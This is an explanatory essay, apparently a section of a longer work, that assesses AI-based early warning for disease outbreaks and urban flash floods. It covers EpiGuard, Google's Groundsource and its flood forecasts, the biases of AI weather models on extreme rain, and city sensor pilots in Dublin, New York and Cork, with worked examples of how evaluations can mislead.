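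Counting copied reports as independent evidence can make an outbreak seem far more likely than it is. Suppose an analyst gives a rumour a 1% chance of being a real outbreak, and a report is ten times as likely to appear if the outbreak is real. One report raises the probability to about 9%, and three independent reports raise it to about 91%. If two of the three only copied the first, the probability should stay at about 9%.

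The repetition did no harm in Wuhan because the reports were true, but repeating a false rumour could set off an unnecessary investigation. *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, by Yang, Shan and colleagues, warns that AI systems could make the problem worse by picking up text written by other AI systems, and recommends recording where each claim originated. This is harder than removing duplicate articles, because two stories with different wording can rest on the same phone call.

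Research reviews can repeat claims in a similar way. In *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance*, Villanueva-Miranda, Xiao and Xie (2025) review 67 publications and list earlier detection among the main benefits of AI. Many of those publications are themselves reviews or proposals, so the evidence includes many fewer than 67 independent tests.

### Social media and epitweetr

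Social media posts about an illness can appear before any news article does, but they are shorter, harder to verify, and unrepresentative of people who don't post. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control developed epitweetr, a free tool that searches posts in several languages for signs of disease.

Francis and Reddy report that epitweetr had a recall of 38% to 52% in a multilingual test in low- and middle-income countries, with many false alarms. Their review takes this figure from another source and does not explain which events the test counted. It also gives two different results for what seems to be the same Kenyan reporting project, so the epitweetr figure is best treated as rough.

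Studies of past epidemics look more encouraging, but the researchers already knew the disease and could choose what to search for. Ganser and colleagues cite work showing that Twitter activity could have produced earlier alerts than official bodies did in the West African Ebola epidemic. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which a language model found people reporting their own COVID-19 symptoms in tweets about a week ahead of official data. Following a known epidemic a week early helps hospitals plan staffing, but it is much easier than noticing a new disease among millions of posts about coughs.

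### EpiGuard and other language-model agents

Recent systems use a language model as an *agent* that plans the work and runs other software. An agent could collect articles, compare them with case counts and draft a report for an epidemiologist. Yang and colleagues describe such a system in detail, but illustrate it with an imaginary outbreak.

*EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working platform from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that covers more than 50 diseases. It relies mainly on official case counts and laboratory data, so it is only partly a successor to HealthMap. When there is enough past data, the agent tests over 30 forecasting models on the most recent weeks and uses the one with the smallest error. If there is little or no past data, a language model instead assigns a risk level based on the available official information.

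In tests, EpiGuard's four-week forecasts had 10% less error than the next best system on Chinese data and 14% less on American data. Most of this accuracy seems to come from the forecasting models rather than the agent. One of those models, Toto 2.0, did slightly better alone than EpiGuard did on the Chinese data, and the best single model was about equal to EpiGuard on the American data. The agent's advantage is that people can use it without knowing in advance which model will suit a disease.

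EpiGuard's published rule for turning forecasts into alerts would produce many alerts. It rates the risk as "critical" if the latest figure is in the top 10% of past figures, and as at least "warning" if it is in the top 25%. If a disease behaves as it did before, the rule will rate about 13 weeks a year as "warning" or higher. For 50 diseases, that is about 650 such ratings a year in each region, not counting those that forecasts trigger. Taken literally, the rule also rates a week with no cases as "critical" if the disease is so rare that nearly all past weeks had none. The working software presumably treats such diseases differently.

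The evidence that EpiGuard warns early comes from one case study. For an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, a parasitic gut infection, its forecast rose before the official notice, while the forecasts of competing systems stayed nearly flat. This is promising, but one chosen outbreak can't show how often the forecast rises when no outbreak follows, or how many outbreaks it misses. The forecasting tests also did not cover cases where the language model sets the risk level without past data, as it would have to for a new disease.

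Replaying old outbreaks would be a poor way to fill this gap. A current language model given a notice about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan could link it to the pandemic, because its training data are full of later accounts. Yang and colleagues call this look-ahead bias and recommend a silent trial instead. For a news-reading system, the trial would have to save each article as it first appeared and record the time of every alert, including false alarms. Analysts who don't know which system raised an alert could then judge whether it was worth investigating.

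## Google's urban flash flood forecasts

Software can also learn to forecast events from news reports of past ones. Google used news reports this way for the urban flash flood forecasts it launched on March 12, 2026. The forecasts appear on Flood Hub, a public website that already covered river floods. Google trained its river model on gauge measurements of water height or flow. Zlydenko and Cohen (2026) explain in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* that no comparable record existed for flash floods, because they can fill streets far from any gauge.

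Google's Gemini language model compiled a list of past floods from the news. A neural network trained on that list now makes the daily forecasts from weather data, without using any news.

### A list of floods from 5 million articles

Google calls the list Groundsource. Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen (2026) describe in *Introducing Groundsource* how they built it. Their software collected articles about flooding in 80 languages and translated them into English. Gemini then identified the articles that reported an actual flood, not a warning or a policy meeting, and extracted the date and place. It used the publication date to convert phrases such as "last Tuesday" into dates. Google's mapping software turned each place name into an outline on a map.

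The last step merged matching places and dates into records. It also discarded floods that covered more than 5,000 square kilometres or lasted more than a week, according to *google groundsource explorer*, a website that summarises the dataset's paper. This removed many slow river floods and left 2.6 million records from 2000 onwards.

Google and ITU's *Disaster risk knowledge*, a page in a catalogue of early-warning tools, both describe these records as 2.6 million flood events. There were fewer separate floods, because a storm that floods ten neighbourhoods can produce ten records. The outlines also show the place named in an article, not the area under water, so an article about flooding in a large city may mark the whole city as flooded.

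The researchers checked 400 of the records by hand, and 60% had both the right place and the right time. Another 22% were close enough to be useful, for example because they had the right district or were within a day of the flood's reported peak. The remaining 18% were unusable. At that rate, nearly half a million records in the full dataset would be unusable. The newsletter article *Google turns news reports into data with Gemini to predict flash floods* mentions cities placed in the wrong country and dates that Gemini made up.

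A flood record whose date is off by one day is good enough for studying long-term trends, but it is less suitable for training a 24-hour forecast because it pairs the flood with the wrong day's weather.

*Groundsource*, a conference abstract by Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026), reports about 800,000 events with a precision of 75%, probably for an earlier version of the dataset. The released version is three times as large and has a higher reported accuracy, but the researchers may have defined a correct record differently.

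They also compared Groundsource with a list of disasters kept by the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), which the United Nations and the European Commission run. GDACS has about 10,000 entries, mostly for events with a large humanitarian impact. Groundsource contained between 85% and 100% of the severe floods that GDACS listed from 2020 to 2026. Severe floods are the ones most likely to make the news, so this result gives little idea of how many small floods are missing from Groundsource.

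### From rainfall to a probability

The forecasting model divides the map into squares of 20 by 20 kilometres and covers only those with more than about 100 people per square kilometre. According to Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*, it uses the past seven days of weather and a forecast for the next 24 hours for each square. The rain data come from satellites, rain gauges, the physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF and an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. The model also uses fixed features of each square, such as its soil, slopes and built-up area.

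The network is of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), which processes a series one time step at a time and carries a summary forward. In simplified form, each number in that summary changes as follows:

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

Here c(t) is the stored number after step t, and g(t) is new information from that step's weather. The network calculates f(t) and i(t), both between 0 and 1, which set how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to add. If f is 0.8 every day, rain from five days ago still has 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its original weight, compared with about 0.2% if f is 0.3. The network can therefore learn that a moderate storm is dangerous after a wet week, when the ground can absorb little more.

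Google's model estimates the probability of a flash flood somewhere in a given square within the next 24 hours. A high probability serves as an alert for a city's duty officer.

Some causes of flooding are missing from the model's inputs. Wittenberg (2026), in *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding*, notes that flash floods depend on local drainage, but the inputs that Google lists include no storm drain maps or local radar. The model also covers only floods caused by weather. Google excludes dam and levee failures, so Flood Hub could show no risk on a day when a dam failure causes a deadly flood in a town downstream.

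### Which street to close

Each alert covers a square of 20 by 20 kilometres, or 400 square kilometres, which is nearly four times the area of Paris. It does not specify which part of the square will flood, or at what hour. (The newsletter wrongly gives the size as 20 square kilometres.)

The resolution also affects the inputs, because Google averages all of them over the square. Suppose a cloudburst drops 80 mm of rain on 25 square kilometres of a city while the other 375 get 5 mm. The average is

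(25 × 80 + 375 × 5) / 400 ≈ 9.7 mm

which is about the same as a day of steady drizzle across the whole square. Other weather data may help the model to tell the two days apart, but the average hides the burst that floods the streets.

In the earlier cost-loss example, closing an underpass for a day is worthwhile when the probability of a flood there exceeds 5%. Suppose the square under alert contains 40 underpasses, a typical flash flood fills two of them, and 40% of alerts are correct. Each underpass then has a 0.4 × 2/40, or 2%, probability of flooding, which is too low to justify closing any of them.

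Cheaper precautions are easier to justify. If putting a drainage crew on call costs 4,000 euros and would prevent 100,000 euros of damage from a flood anywhere in the square, it pays off when the probability of a flood is above 4%, and the alert's probability is 40%. Zlydenko and Cohen cite an estimate that even 12 hours' notice can reduce flash flood damage by 60%, but much of that benefit depends on knowing where to act. Deciding whether to close a particular road requires local evidence, such as readings from a water-level sensor in the underpass. Cities such as Barcelona and Manila have their own sensor-based systems, which are costly to install and calibrate.

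Smaller squares would help, but they make forecasting harder. *DELUGE* (Kawakami, Cayan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to estimate where heavy rain leads to flood insurance claims in the United States. Its squares are just over a kilometre wide, so nearly 300 would fit into one of Google's. Averaged across all possible alert thresholds, the model's precision was about 24%, compared with 0.25% for random guessing, but about three out of four flagged squares would still have had no claim that day. Kawakami and colleagues add that street flooding can occur at scales even smaller than their squares.

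### Precision and recall from different lists

Google measured precision against the news-derived floods in Groundsource and recall against the large floods listed by GDACS. Using GDACS makes sense if the aim is to see how well the model catches the worst floods, but it means precision and recall are based on different sets of events.

For example, newspapers in a hypothetical country report 2,000 floods, 50 of which are large enough for the disaster list. A warning system issues 500 alerts, each of which can match one flood.

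| Reference record | Floods on the list | Floods caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 2,000 | 220 | 44% | 11% |
| Disaster list | 50 | 11 | 2% | 22% |

Google's method would give the system a precision of 44% and a recall of 22%. A reader who combined both figures in one table of hits, misses and false alarms would conclude that the system catches 22% of all floods, which is twice the true share for reported floods. The figures also can't be used to calculate what the alerts would save a city, because that requires hits and misses for the same kind of flood.

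Google published its results by country on coloured maps that do not distinguish between values above 50%. Zlydenko and Cohen report that precision and recall in much of South America and Southeast Asia match those in the richest countries. However, floods are more frequent in some countries than in others, so forecasts with the same precision can differ in skill.

The researchers suspected that their precision figures were too low, because a correct alert counts as false if no newspaper covered the flood. They checked 100 alerts per continent by hand and found that real floods had followed many of the apparent false alarms. This supports their suspicion, although they give no corrected figures. A sample of 100 would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way for a continent, and would be too small to judge most individual countries.

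Manual checking can also count too many alerts as correct. On a day of heavy rain, someone who searches 400 square kilometres for a flooded road will often find one, even if the flooding was too minor to justify an alert. Because the audit started from alerts, it could not identify floods that the model had missed.

### The comparison with the National Weather Service

To show how hard flash floods are to forecast, Google applied the same scoring method to US National Weather Service flash flood warnings, converted to 20-kilometre squares and 24-hour periods. It estimated a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%. Zlydenko and Cohen conclude that their model achieves similar results in many of the countries where floods are most frequent.

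The conversion could raise or lower the Weather Service's measured accuracy. A warning that misses the flooded street by five kilometres, or expires an hour too early, can still count as a hit if the flood falls in the same square and the same 24 hours. But the service draws its warning areas around storms, so a small area can overlap the corners of four squares. If each square counts as a separate alert and the flood occurs in only one, a correct warning becomes one hit and three false alarms. Google didn't explain in its announcement how it handled such overlaps.

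The disaster list may also lower the Weather Service's recall because it can include river and coastal floods, for which the service issues other types of warning. If Google counted only flash flood warnings, those events would appear as misses even when the service had warned people. In *Dissecting Groundsource*, rdjarbeng (2026) could not verify the two percentages from the released data and recommends checking them against the service's own statistics.

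Even with perfect matching, the comparison would leave out the main advantage of the official warnings, their specificity. A warning for 50 square kilometres and three hours covers an eighth of the area and an eighth of the time of a Google alert. That makes it 64 times as specific, but on the grid it scores no higher than an alert for the entire square and day. The comparison also leaves out Google's advantage in lead time. Its forecasts can come up to a day ahead, while a warning based on radar may come minutes before the flood.

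The estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that flash floods are hard to forecast even with radar and trained staff, and it suggests that Google's model could be valuable in countries that have neither. It is not evidence that the model could replace warnings for a particular valley or neighbourhood.

An independent test of the urban flash flood model would be more convincing. The code Google released in June 2026 is for its river model and does not include the urban one. Nearing and Cohen (2026) report in *The next chapter in flood resilience* that the Czech national weather and water service, which had helped to test the river model before the release, found the model's forecasts comparable in quality to those of traditional, locally calibrated models.

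### Floods that never reach the news

Gaps in news coverage affect the model's training as well as its scoring. Suppose two towns each get 60 mm of rain ten times and flood every time. Newspapers report nine of the floods in one town and three in the other. A model trained on those reports will learn a flood probability of about 90% for the first town and 30% for the second, if it can tell the towns apart. Google's model may be able to, because its inputs include land use and human impacts, which are probably related to how much news a place produces. With an alert threshold of 40%, the second town would get no alerts for these floods.

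Scoring the model against news reports would hide much of this failure. Seven of the second town's ten floods are not in the record, so failing to predict them wouldn't count against the model. If the model did correctly predict all ten, seven of its alerts would count as false alarms, which would push its developers to make it alert even less often. The model's probabilities may also be too low in places with little news coverage, in which case a city that used them in a cost-loss calculation would act too rarely.

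The gaps appear large in the released data. In a count by region, rdjarbeng found that Africa had 4.2% of the records, despite having about 17% of the world's population, while Europe had 22.3%. Some of this difference could reflect where floods happen, but rdjarbeng attributes it mainly to a shortage of digitised African news and to languages that the software doesn't handle well. The same weakness limits systems that search the news for disease outbreaks.

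Coverage also varies over time. About 65% of the records date from 2020 or later, and only 1.5% from 2000 to 2009. The annual total rose from about 198,000 in 2020 to 402,000 in 2024. The growth of online news probably explains much of this rise, though floods may also have become more frequent, so the counts are a poor measure of how flooding has changed. The records contain no links to the original articles and no measure of severity, so suspicious records are hard for outsiders to check.

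*The Course of News Events* (Madureira, Niekler and de Brito, 2026) compared 25 years of German news about landslides with EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and found even wider gaps between the two. For 58% of the 2,014 landslide events in the database, it found no German coverage that began around the right date. Only 16% of the 4,567 bursts of landslide coverage matched a database entry. Many of the rest concerned old disasters, court cases or general risks, and some were software errors. Groundsource should miss fewer events, since it draws on 80 languages and includes local news, but the study gives reason not to treat either news or an official list as complete.

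*How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026), a related study of the German landslide data, points out that errors do the most damage in countries with few records. If Gemini mistakenly assigned one in a thousand of North America's 412,000 flood records to one small country with 400 genuine records, more than half of that country's list would be false.

Google leaves countries with fewer than ten recorded floods off its maps because their scores would be too noisy. Even with ten floods, if the model caught four, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Zlydenko and Cohen acknowledge that for many African countries there is too little data beyond Groundsource to estimate the model's accuracy reliably.

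Other records could fill some of the gaps, but they are also incomplete. Satellites can miss a short flood if clouds block the view or they pass over too late. Insurance claims leave out roughly two-thirds of flood losses in the United States, where many losses are uninsured. Kawakami and colleagues had to move the dates of 13% of the claims to match the rain, and discarded another 6% because no heavy rain had fallen within three days. These changes probably removed many errors, but they also prevented the model from learning about floods that the rainfall data had missed.

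### Do AI models underestimate the heaviest rain?

The accuracy of Google's flood model depends on the rain forecasts it uses, one of which comes from an AI weather model. Many such models are trained to minimise squared error, which favours cautious forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 100 mm on one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other dry. Forecasting 50 mm for both gives an average squared error of 50², or 2,500. Forecasting 100 mm for one town and none for the other gives an error of zero half the time and 100² the other half, an average of 5,000. Training therefore favours forecasting 50 mm for both towns, although neither will get that amount. A traditional physics model simulates one possible outcome, so it can produce the full 100 mm but may put it over the wrong town.

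Several comparisons with measured rain have found the expected shortfall. *MAUSAM* (2025) assessed several AI models during the South Asian monsoon and found that three of them, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, underestimated extreme rain a day ahead. *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) compared GraphCast's forecasts with satellite-based rainfall estimates and found that the forecasts put the daily total that marks the wettest 5% more than 9 mm too low and under-represented the rarest extremes even more.

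GraphCast also had trouble in South Korea. Breeze in Busan's *What an Accurate Rainfall Forecast Can Still Miss* (2026) reports on a study of ten very wet days in the summer of 2020, in which GraphCast missed peaks of more than 100 mm on eight days. It still matched the overall pattern of rain across the country better than a physics model with a similar resolution (a correlation of 0.54 versus 0.46). The largest shortfall was in the mountains, where rising air produces extra rain. Gauges there recorded about 20 mm more than in a nearby region, while GraphCast forecast only 8 mm more and the physics model 14 mm.

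Not all AI models share this weakness. *Improving Post-Processing for Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Deep Learning* (2025) tested forecasts of at least 50 mm of rain in six hours over Korea in the summer of 2024. GraphCast did worst. A deep-learning system trained to produce realistic rain patterns as well as keep errors small did best, ahead of high-resolution physics models. Breeze in Busan describes a regional AI model for the western United States that had a finer grid than a global model and represented heavy rain better, although it still underestimated some of the largest totals.

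Other researchers argue that the usual tests are unfair to AI. A test that covers only days when extreme weather occurred ignores false alarms, so a model that constantly predicted disaster would do well. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested three AI models and ECMWF's main physics model on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models' errors were mostly misses, while the physics model's were mostly false alarms. The physics model tended to do best when the researchers scored only the days with records, but the AI models generally did better when false alarms also counted.

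One of those scores penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. The city with the underpass needs the opposite, since a missed flood there does as much harm as 20 unnecessary closures. The best model for one user may therefore be a poor choice for another.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of AI rain forecasts. The study corrected each model's forecasts statistically before scoring them, so that a model was not penalised for consistently forecasting too little rain. GraphCast then beat the physics model on record 24-hour rainfall at every lead time from one to ten days. But the grid squares were about 165 kilometres wide at the equator, each covering the area of about 70 of the squares in Google's flash flood forecasts. The study also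 scored the forecasts against ERA5, a computer reconstruction of past weather on which GraphCast had been trained. *MAUSAM* found that AI forecasts were closer to ERA5 than to measurements on the ground, so the result may not apply to a cloudburst over a city.

Newer AI models produce many possible forecasts instead of one average, which should reduce the smoothing. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that four such models beat ECMWF's physics-based equivalent on record heat and cold at almost every lead time. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also found that the newer models did better on record heat. Neither study tested rain, and good results for heat may not apply to rain. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather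 Models for Extreme Events* (2025) found that AI models were much better at temperature extremes, which cover large areas, than at rainfall extremes, which depend on small-scale processes.

Tests of rain forecasts can also mislead if they include too many wet days. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) examined an AI model for short-term rain forecasts. On a test set with extra rainy cases, the model appeared to forecast light rain too rarely, at 0.69 times the observed frequency. On a representative set, it forecast light rain too often, at 1.54 times the observed frequency, and under-predicted stronger rain. Developers who used only the wet test set would have missed both problems.

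The evidence that GraphCast underestimates the heaviest local rain is fairly strong, but Google didn't specify in its announcement which DeepMind model its flash flood forecasts use. The flood model could also correct part of a consistent error. If a forecast of 50 mm has usually meant 90 mm of actual rain, the network can learn from past floods that a 50 mm forecast is dangerous. It can't detect a cloudburst if the rain forecast looks the same as on an ordinary wet day, and averaging rain over 400 square kilometres makes the two harder to tell apart. An officer who looks directly at the AI rain forecast gets no such correction, and could see a total below the city's danger level on the morning of a flood.

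## City flood sensors and local AI pilots, with Dublin as the example

Google's flash flood forecasts work without local sensors, but a city with its own rain and river gauges can try to make more precise ones. In November 2026, Dublin City Council announced a pilot of an AI system that could warn of major floods 13 to 21 hours ahead (Costa, *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin City*, 2026).

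### The Dublin pilot

The council's partner, EMR, won the contract to maintain the city's flood sensors in 2021. The network then had 69 stations for rain, rivers and tides, according to TechCentral.ie's *EMR inks flood management contract with Dublin City Council* (2021). It alerts staff when a reading passes a preset threshold. This simple rule uses no AI, and it can't trigger an alert until the rain has fallen or the water has risen.

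South East Radio's *AI Flood Prediction Project Could Be Rolled Out Nationwide* describes a pilot that adds a flood forecast, using ten years of historical data and analysing river levels, rainfall patterns and forecasts from Met Éireann, Ireland's national weather service. The system would send messages to both council staff and homeowners.

A lead time of 13 hours or more depends heavily on the weather forecast. Zlydenko and Cohen note that flash floods typically come within six hours of heavy rain. To give 13 hours' notice, the system has to issue its alert at least seven hours before the heavy rain, when the gauges may show nothing unusual. The gauges can still help by showing how full the rivers are after a wet week.

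Neither South East Radio nor The Dublin Channel's *Dublin partners plan smarter alerts for severe flooding*, a short summary of the council's announcement, reports how many past floods were used in any test or how many false alarms and misses there were. Ireland's environment minister says the project shows real promise, but the 21-hour lead time is hard to interpret without those figures, because it could be typical of many floods or come from a single one.

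Ten years of data may include few serious floods. A gauge that reports every 15 minutes produces about 350,000 readings in that time, but if its river floods badly every other year, those readings cover only five serious floods. The damage also varies widely from year to year. In The Irish Times' *High tech flood detectors to be deployed in Dublin*, a council official put flood damage to the city's infrastructure at €2 million to €100 million a year, with an average of about €8 million. Testing a system only on data from years with less damage gives little idea of how it would handle the worst floods.

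Some floods may also barely show up in river data. In February 2026 a gauge in Dublin recorded 46 mm of rain over an evening and night, 9.6 mm of it in one hour. Runoff from already saturated ground flooded roads and properties in Clongriffin and Ballymun, according to Dublin City Council's *Weather Event Dublin City* (2026). This kind of flooding depends on drains and slopes as well as rivers, so a model that forecasts river levels well could still miss it.

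### Two ways a test on past floods can mislead

Developers often test a flood model by replaying old storms. This is quick and cheap, but it can make the model seem to perform much better than it will in live use.

One cause is that the replay uses the rain that gauges measured, while in live use the model would have only a forecast. Take a simple model that raises an alert when the 24-hour rain total exceeds 40 mm, and six invented storms:

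| Storm | Measured rain | Rain forecast the day before | Flood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 mm | 30 mm | Yes |
| B | 55 mm | 48 mm | Yes |
| C | 42 mm | 25 mm | Yes |
| D | 60 mm | 44 mm | Yes |
| E | 28 mm | 45 mm | No |
| F | 33 mm | 31 mm | No |

With measured rain, the model catches all four floods and raises no false alarms. With the forecasts, the same model catches only B and D and raises a false alarm for E, so its recall falls from 100% to 50% and its precision from 100% to 67%.

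The problem is smaller on large rivers, which may take days to rise after the rain has fallen. The *FloodWarnTech Synthesis Report*, a study for Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, ran a river model in three catchments with rain data from different sources and concluded that flood warnings for large rivers work best with good real-time rain measurements. On a small city river, much of the rain hasn't fallen yet 13 hours before a flood.

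Developers can avoid the problem by replaying the forecasts that the weather service issued at the time. This may slightly understate how well the model would perform today, since forecasts from ten years ago were probably less accurate than current ones. As with late health reports, the replay should also leave out measurements that would not have arrived in time, such as readings from a rain gauge that an observer checks once a day.

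A replay can also mislead if the test floods influenced the model's design. The obvious case is a model trained on the same floods, but developers can cause the problem without training on them at all. Suppose they build 20 versions of a model, test each on the same six floods and keep the best. Even if every version has only a 50% chance of catching any given flood, the chance that a particular version catches at least five of the six is 7/64, or 11%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

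1 − (57/64)²⁰ ≈ 90%

The developers could then truthfully report that their model caught five of six floods, though it would catch only half of future ones. The effect is smaller in practice because real versions of a model resemble one another, but choosing an alert threshold or a set of inputs after seeing the test results causes the same problem.

Splitting data at random can also let test floods influence a model. If developers randomly assign individual hours to training and testing, they may train the model on a storm's data from 3 p.m. and 5 p.m. and test it on data from 4 p.m. They should hold back whole storms for testing, preferably the most recent ones, and use them only once.

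A silent trial avoids both problems because it uses real forecasts and floods that happen after the developers finish the model. However, a city may wait years for enough major floods. Dublin's pilot could begin as a silent trial if the council saves every forecast and alert as issued.

### How flood sensors work and fail

Even a well-tested model depends on its sensors. Many sites now use an ultrasonic sensor under a bridge, according to *Wavelet-Guided Water-Level Estimation for ISAC* (2025). It sends a short pulse of sound downwards and times the echo from the water. The same method works above a street, where the depth of a flood is

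depth = h − (v × t) / 2

Here h is the sensor's height above the dry road, v is the speed of sound and t is the time until the echo returns. For a sensor 3 metres up, the echo takes about 17.5 milliseconds to return from a dry road and 15.7 milliseconds from water 30 cm deep. Sound travels about 2% slower at 10°C than at 20°C. If this sensor assumed 20°C on a 10°C day, it would place the surface 5 cm too low and mistake 5 cm of water for a dry road. A built-in thermometer can correct this unless the sun has heated the casing.

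A pressure sensor sits in the water and measures the weight of the water above it. Ten centimetres of water add about 1 kilopascal. The reading also includes air pressure, which a storm can lower by 3 kilopascals, so an uncorrected sensor could read 30 cm too low when a flood arrives. Researchers used pressure sensors that correct for this to monitor how quickly rain drains from planted areas in Detroit. The sensors are accurate to within about 0.8 cm, according to *Measuring city-scale green infrastructure drawdown dynamics using internet-connected sensors in Detroit* (2023).

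Rain gauges often use two small buckets on a seesaw and count each time a full bucket tips. They can undercount in very intense rain, because water keeps pouring in while a bucket is tipping.

All three types can fail in ways that look like ordinary readings:

| Fault | Effect on the data | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves block a rain gauge's funnel | Too little rain | Miss |
| Rubbish or a parked car sits under an ultrasonic sensor | Water on a dry road | False alarm |
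| A sensor's readings drift over months | A growing error in one direction | Either |
| The battery, power supply or mobile signal fails | No new readings | Miss, if software assumes that all is well |
| The flood covers the sensor or sweeps it away | Frozen, absurd or missing readings | Miss, or no record of the peak |

Sensor drift is easy to overlook. If a sensor reads 1 cm lower each month, then after a year an alert set for 50 cm of water won't go off until the water reaches 62 cm. Regular checks against a measuring rod would reveal the error, but they take up workers' time. The Detroit team replaces the whole sensor when it malfunctions, which takes only a few minutes in the field, but a crew may not be able to reach the sensor during a flood.

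Cost limits how many spare sensors a city can buy. The Detroit sensors cost about $1,000 each to build and $25 a year to run, while *Wavelet-Guided Water-Level Estimation for ISAC* puts the cost of a pressure or radar sensor with solar power and a modem at more than $2,000. The paper explores measuring water levels with radio signals from existing mobile masts. The masts' antennas usually stand well above flood level, and Australian sites have standby power for at least eight hours. A power cut that outlasts the standby supply would still shut down the masts and cut off any ordinary sensor that sends its data through them.

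### Sensors that fail together

Suppose a model uses readings from three sensors, each of which works 95% of the time. If they fail independently, all three work 0.95³, or 86%, of the time. The model is missing at least one reading for about one hour in seven. But all three would fail at once for only about an hour a year, so the model would nearly always have at least one reading.

Storms make this calculation too optimistic. Suppose storms take up 2% of the year and each sensor works only 70% of the time during them. A sensor that works 95.5% of the rest of the time will still average 95% over the year, so the city's annual statistics will look the same. But the chance of having all three readings during a storm is much lower. If the sensors share a power line or phone mast, a single fault can also remove every reading.

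| Situation | All three work | None works |
|---|---|---|
| 95% each, independent failures | 86% | 0.01% |
| 95% each, one shared cause of failure | 95% | 5% |
| 70% each during storms, independent failures | 34% | 3% |

When sensors fail from a shared cause, all of them are working at the same time more often than if they failed independently, but they can no longer back one another up. A city therefore needs to know which sensors depend on the same equipment and how often they worked during past storms, as well as their average availability over the year.

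Many forecasting programs need a number for every input, so developers may fill in a missing reading with the sensor's usual value or its last reading. In an invented example, a river normally stands at 0.5 metres and triggers an alert at 1.5 metres. Its sensor loses its signal just before 8 p.m.

| Time | Actual level | Gap filled with usual level | Gap filled with last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
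| 6 p.m. | 0.9 m | 0.9 m | 0.9 m |
| 7 p.m. | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 8 p.m. | 1.6 m | 0.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 9 p.m. | 2.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.2 m |

Neither method produces an alert. Substituting the usual level is more dangerous because the river then appears to have dropped by 70 cm in an hour. If a neural network receives this value and it isn't marked as artificial, the network may also lower its flood forecast for places downstream.

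Filling gaps in the data can also damage the historical record. If someone later draws a straight line between the last reading before the flood and the first one after it, the peak disappears, and a model trained on that record will learn that the storm caused no flood.

A safer design marks missing readings in the model's input and includes storm outages in its training data. Staff should also get an alert when a sensor stops reporting, since the failure can itself be evidence of a flood. The underpass in the earlier cost-loss example floods on 4 days a year and is worth closing when the probability of a flood exceeds 5%. If its sensor fails on 30% of flood days and 5% of other days, a failure raises the odds of a flood sixfold, from 4:361 to 24:361, which is a probability of about 6%. Under these assumptions, the city should close the underpass whenever the sensor fails, unless someone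 can check the road.

### FloodNet, StopFloods and FloodAI

Three other local projects have published more about their methods than about their accuracy. The FloodNet figures below come from Derouin (2024), *Alerting communities to hyperlocalized urban flooding*. *€1 million in funding for StopFloods to develop AI-powered localised flood forecasting*, a sponsored article by Irish Times Content Studio, describes the StopFloods project in Cork. The Local Government Association's *Northumberland County Council- FloodAI, using AI to detect flash floods* describes the FloodAI project in Northumberland, England.

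| Project | What it provides | Results given |
|---|---|---|
| FloodNet, New York | Live measurements of street flooding | 360 floods recorded by 87 sensors from October 2020 to May 2023 |
| StopFloods, Cork | A map of flood risk for the next 36 hours | A prototype "validated against past events", with no figures |
| FloodAI, Northumberland | Flash flood forecasts for six river catchments | None |

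FloodNet has the strongest evidence, but it measures floods and does not forecast them. *FloodNet* (Mydlarz, Challagonda and colleagues, 2024) describes the network's low-cost ultrasonic sensors, which can trigger alerts when water appears on a street. An alert may come soon enough to stop the next driver, but it leaves no time to protect the street. In 2024 the team was still adjusting the thresholds for detecting a flood. The network had 87 sensors in a city of about 780 square kilometres, or about one per 9 square kilometres, so most streets had no sensor.

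The measurements could be at least as valuable for testing forecasts. New York City lists checking flood predictions and informing road closures among their uses. A sensor can record a shallow flood at 3 a.m. that nobody notices and no news report mentions. But if the sensor fails during a storm, a correct flood forecast for that street may count as a false alarm. Groups in New Jersey, Brazil and Puerto Rico are adapting the design, according to NYU Tandon's *New York City's flood sensors inspire global networks to monitor street-level flooding*. More cities may therefore soon have similar records.

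The StopFloods researchers at the University of Galway had built a detailed physics simulation of how the River Lee and the sea flood Cork, but it needs too much computing time for live forecasts. They now train an AI model to reproduce the simulation's results quickly. Even if the AI model did this perfectly, it would repeat the simulation's mistakes, and errors in the rain and tide forecasts would add to them. A test of StopFloods should therefore compare its forecasts with real floods as well as with the simulation.

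The claim of validation against past events is also hard to assess, because the sponsored article does not list the events. The work grew out of an effort to explain Cork's 2009 flood, and the researchers built the simulation to reproduce it. If that flood is one of the test events, success on it is weak evidence. The article describes real-time forecasting as the next step. The Irish Times (2025) reported that the team would pilot forecasts in Cork, Limerick and Galway detailed enough to show the risk on each street.

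StopFloods' dashboard will show the AI forecast beside the tide heights, weather data and risk maps that flood managers already use, as TechCentral.ie's *Midleton Flood* explains. This is sensible because an officer can then see when the forecast conflicts with the other evidence. Tom McDermott, who co-leads the project, says officials currently have to weigh all these factors themselves, sometimes "on a Zoom call at midnight".

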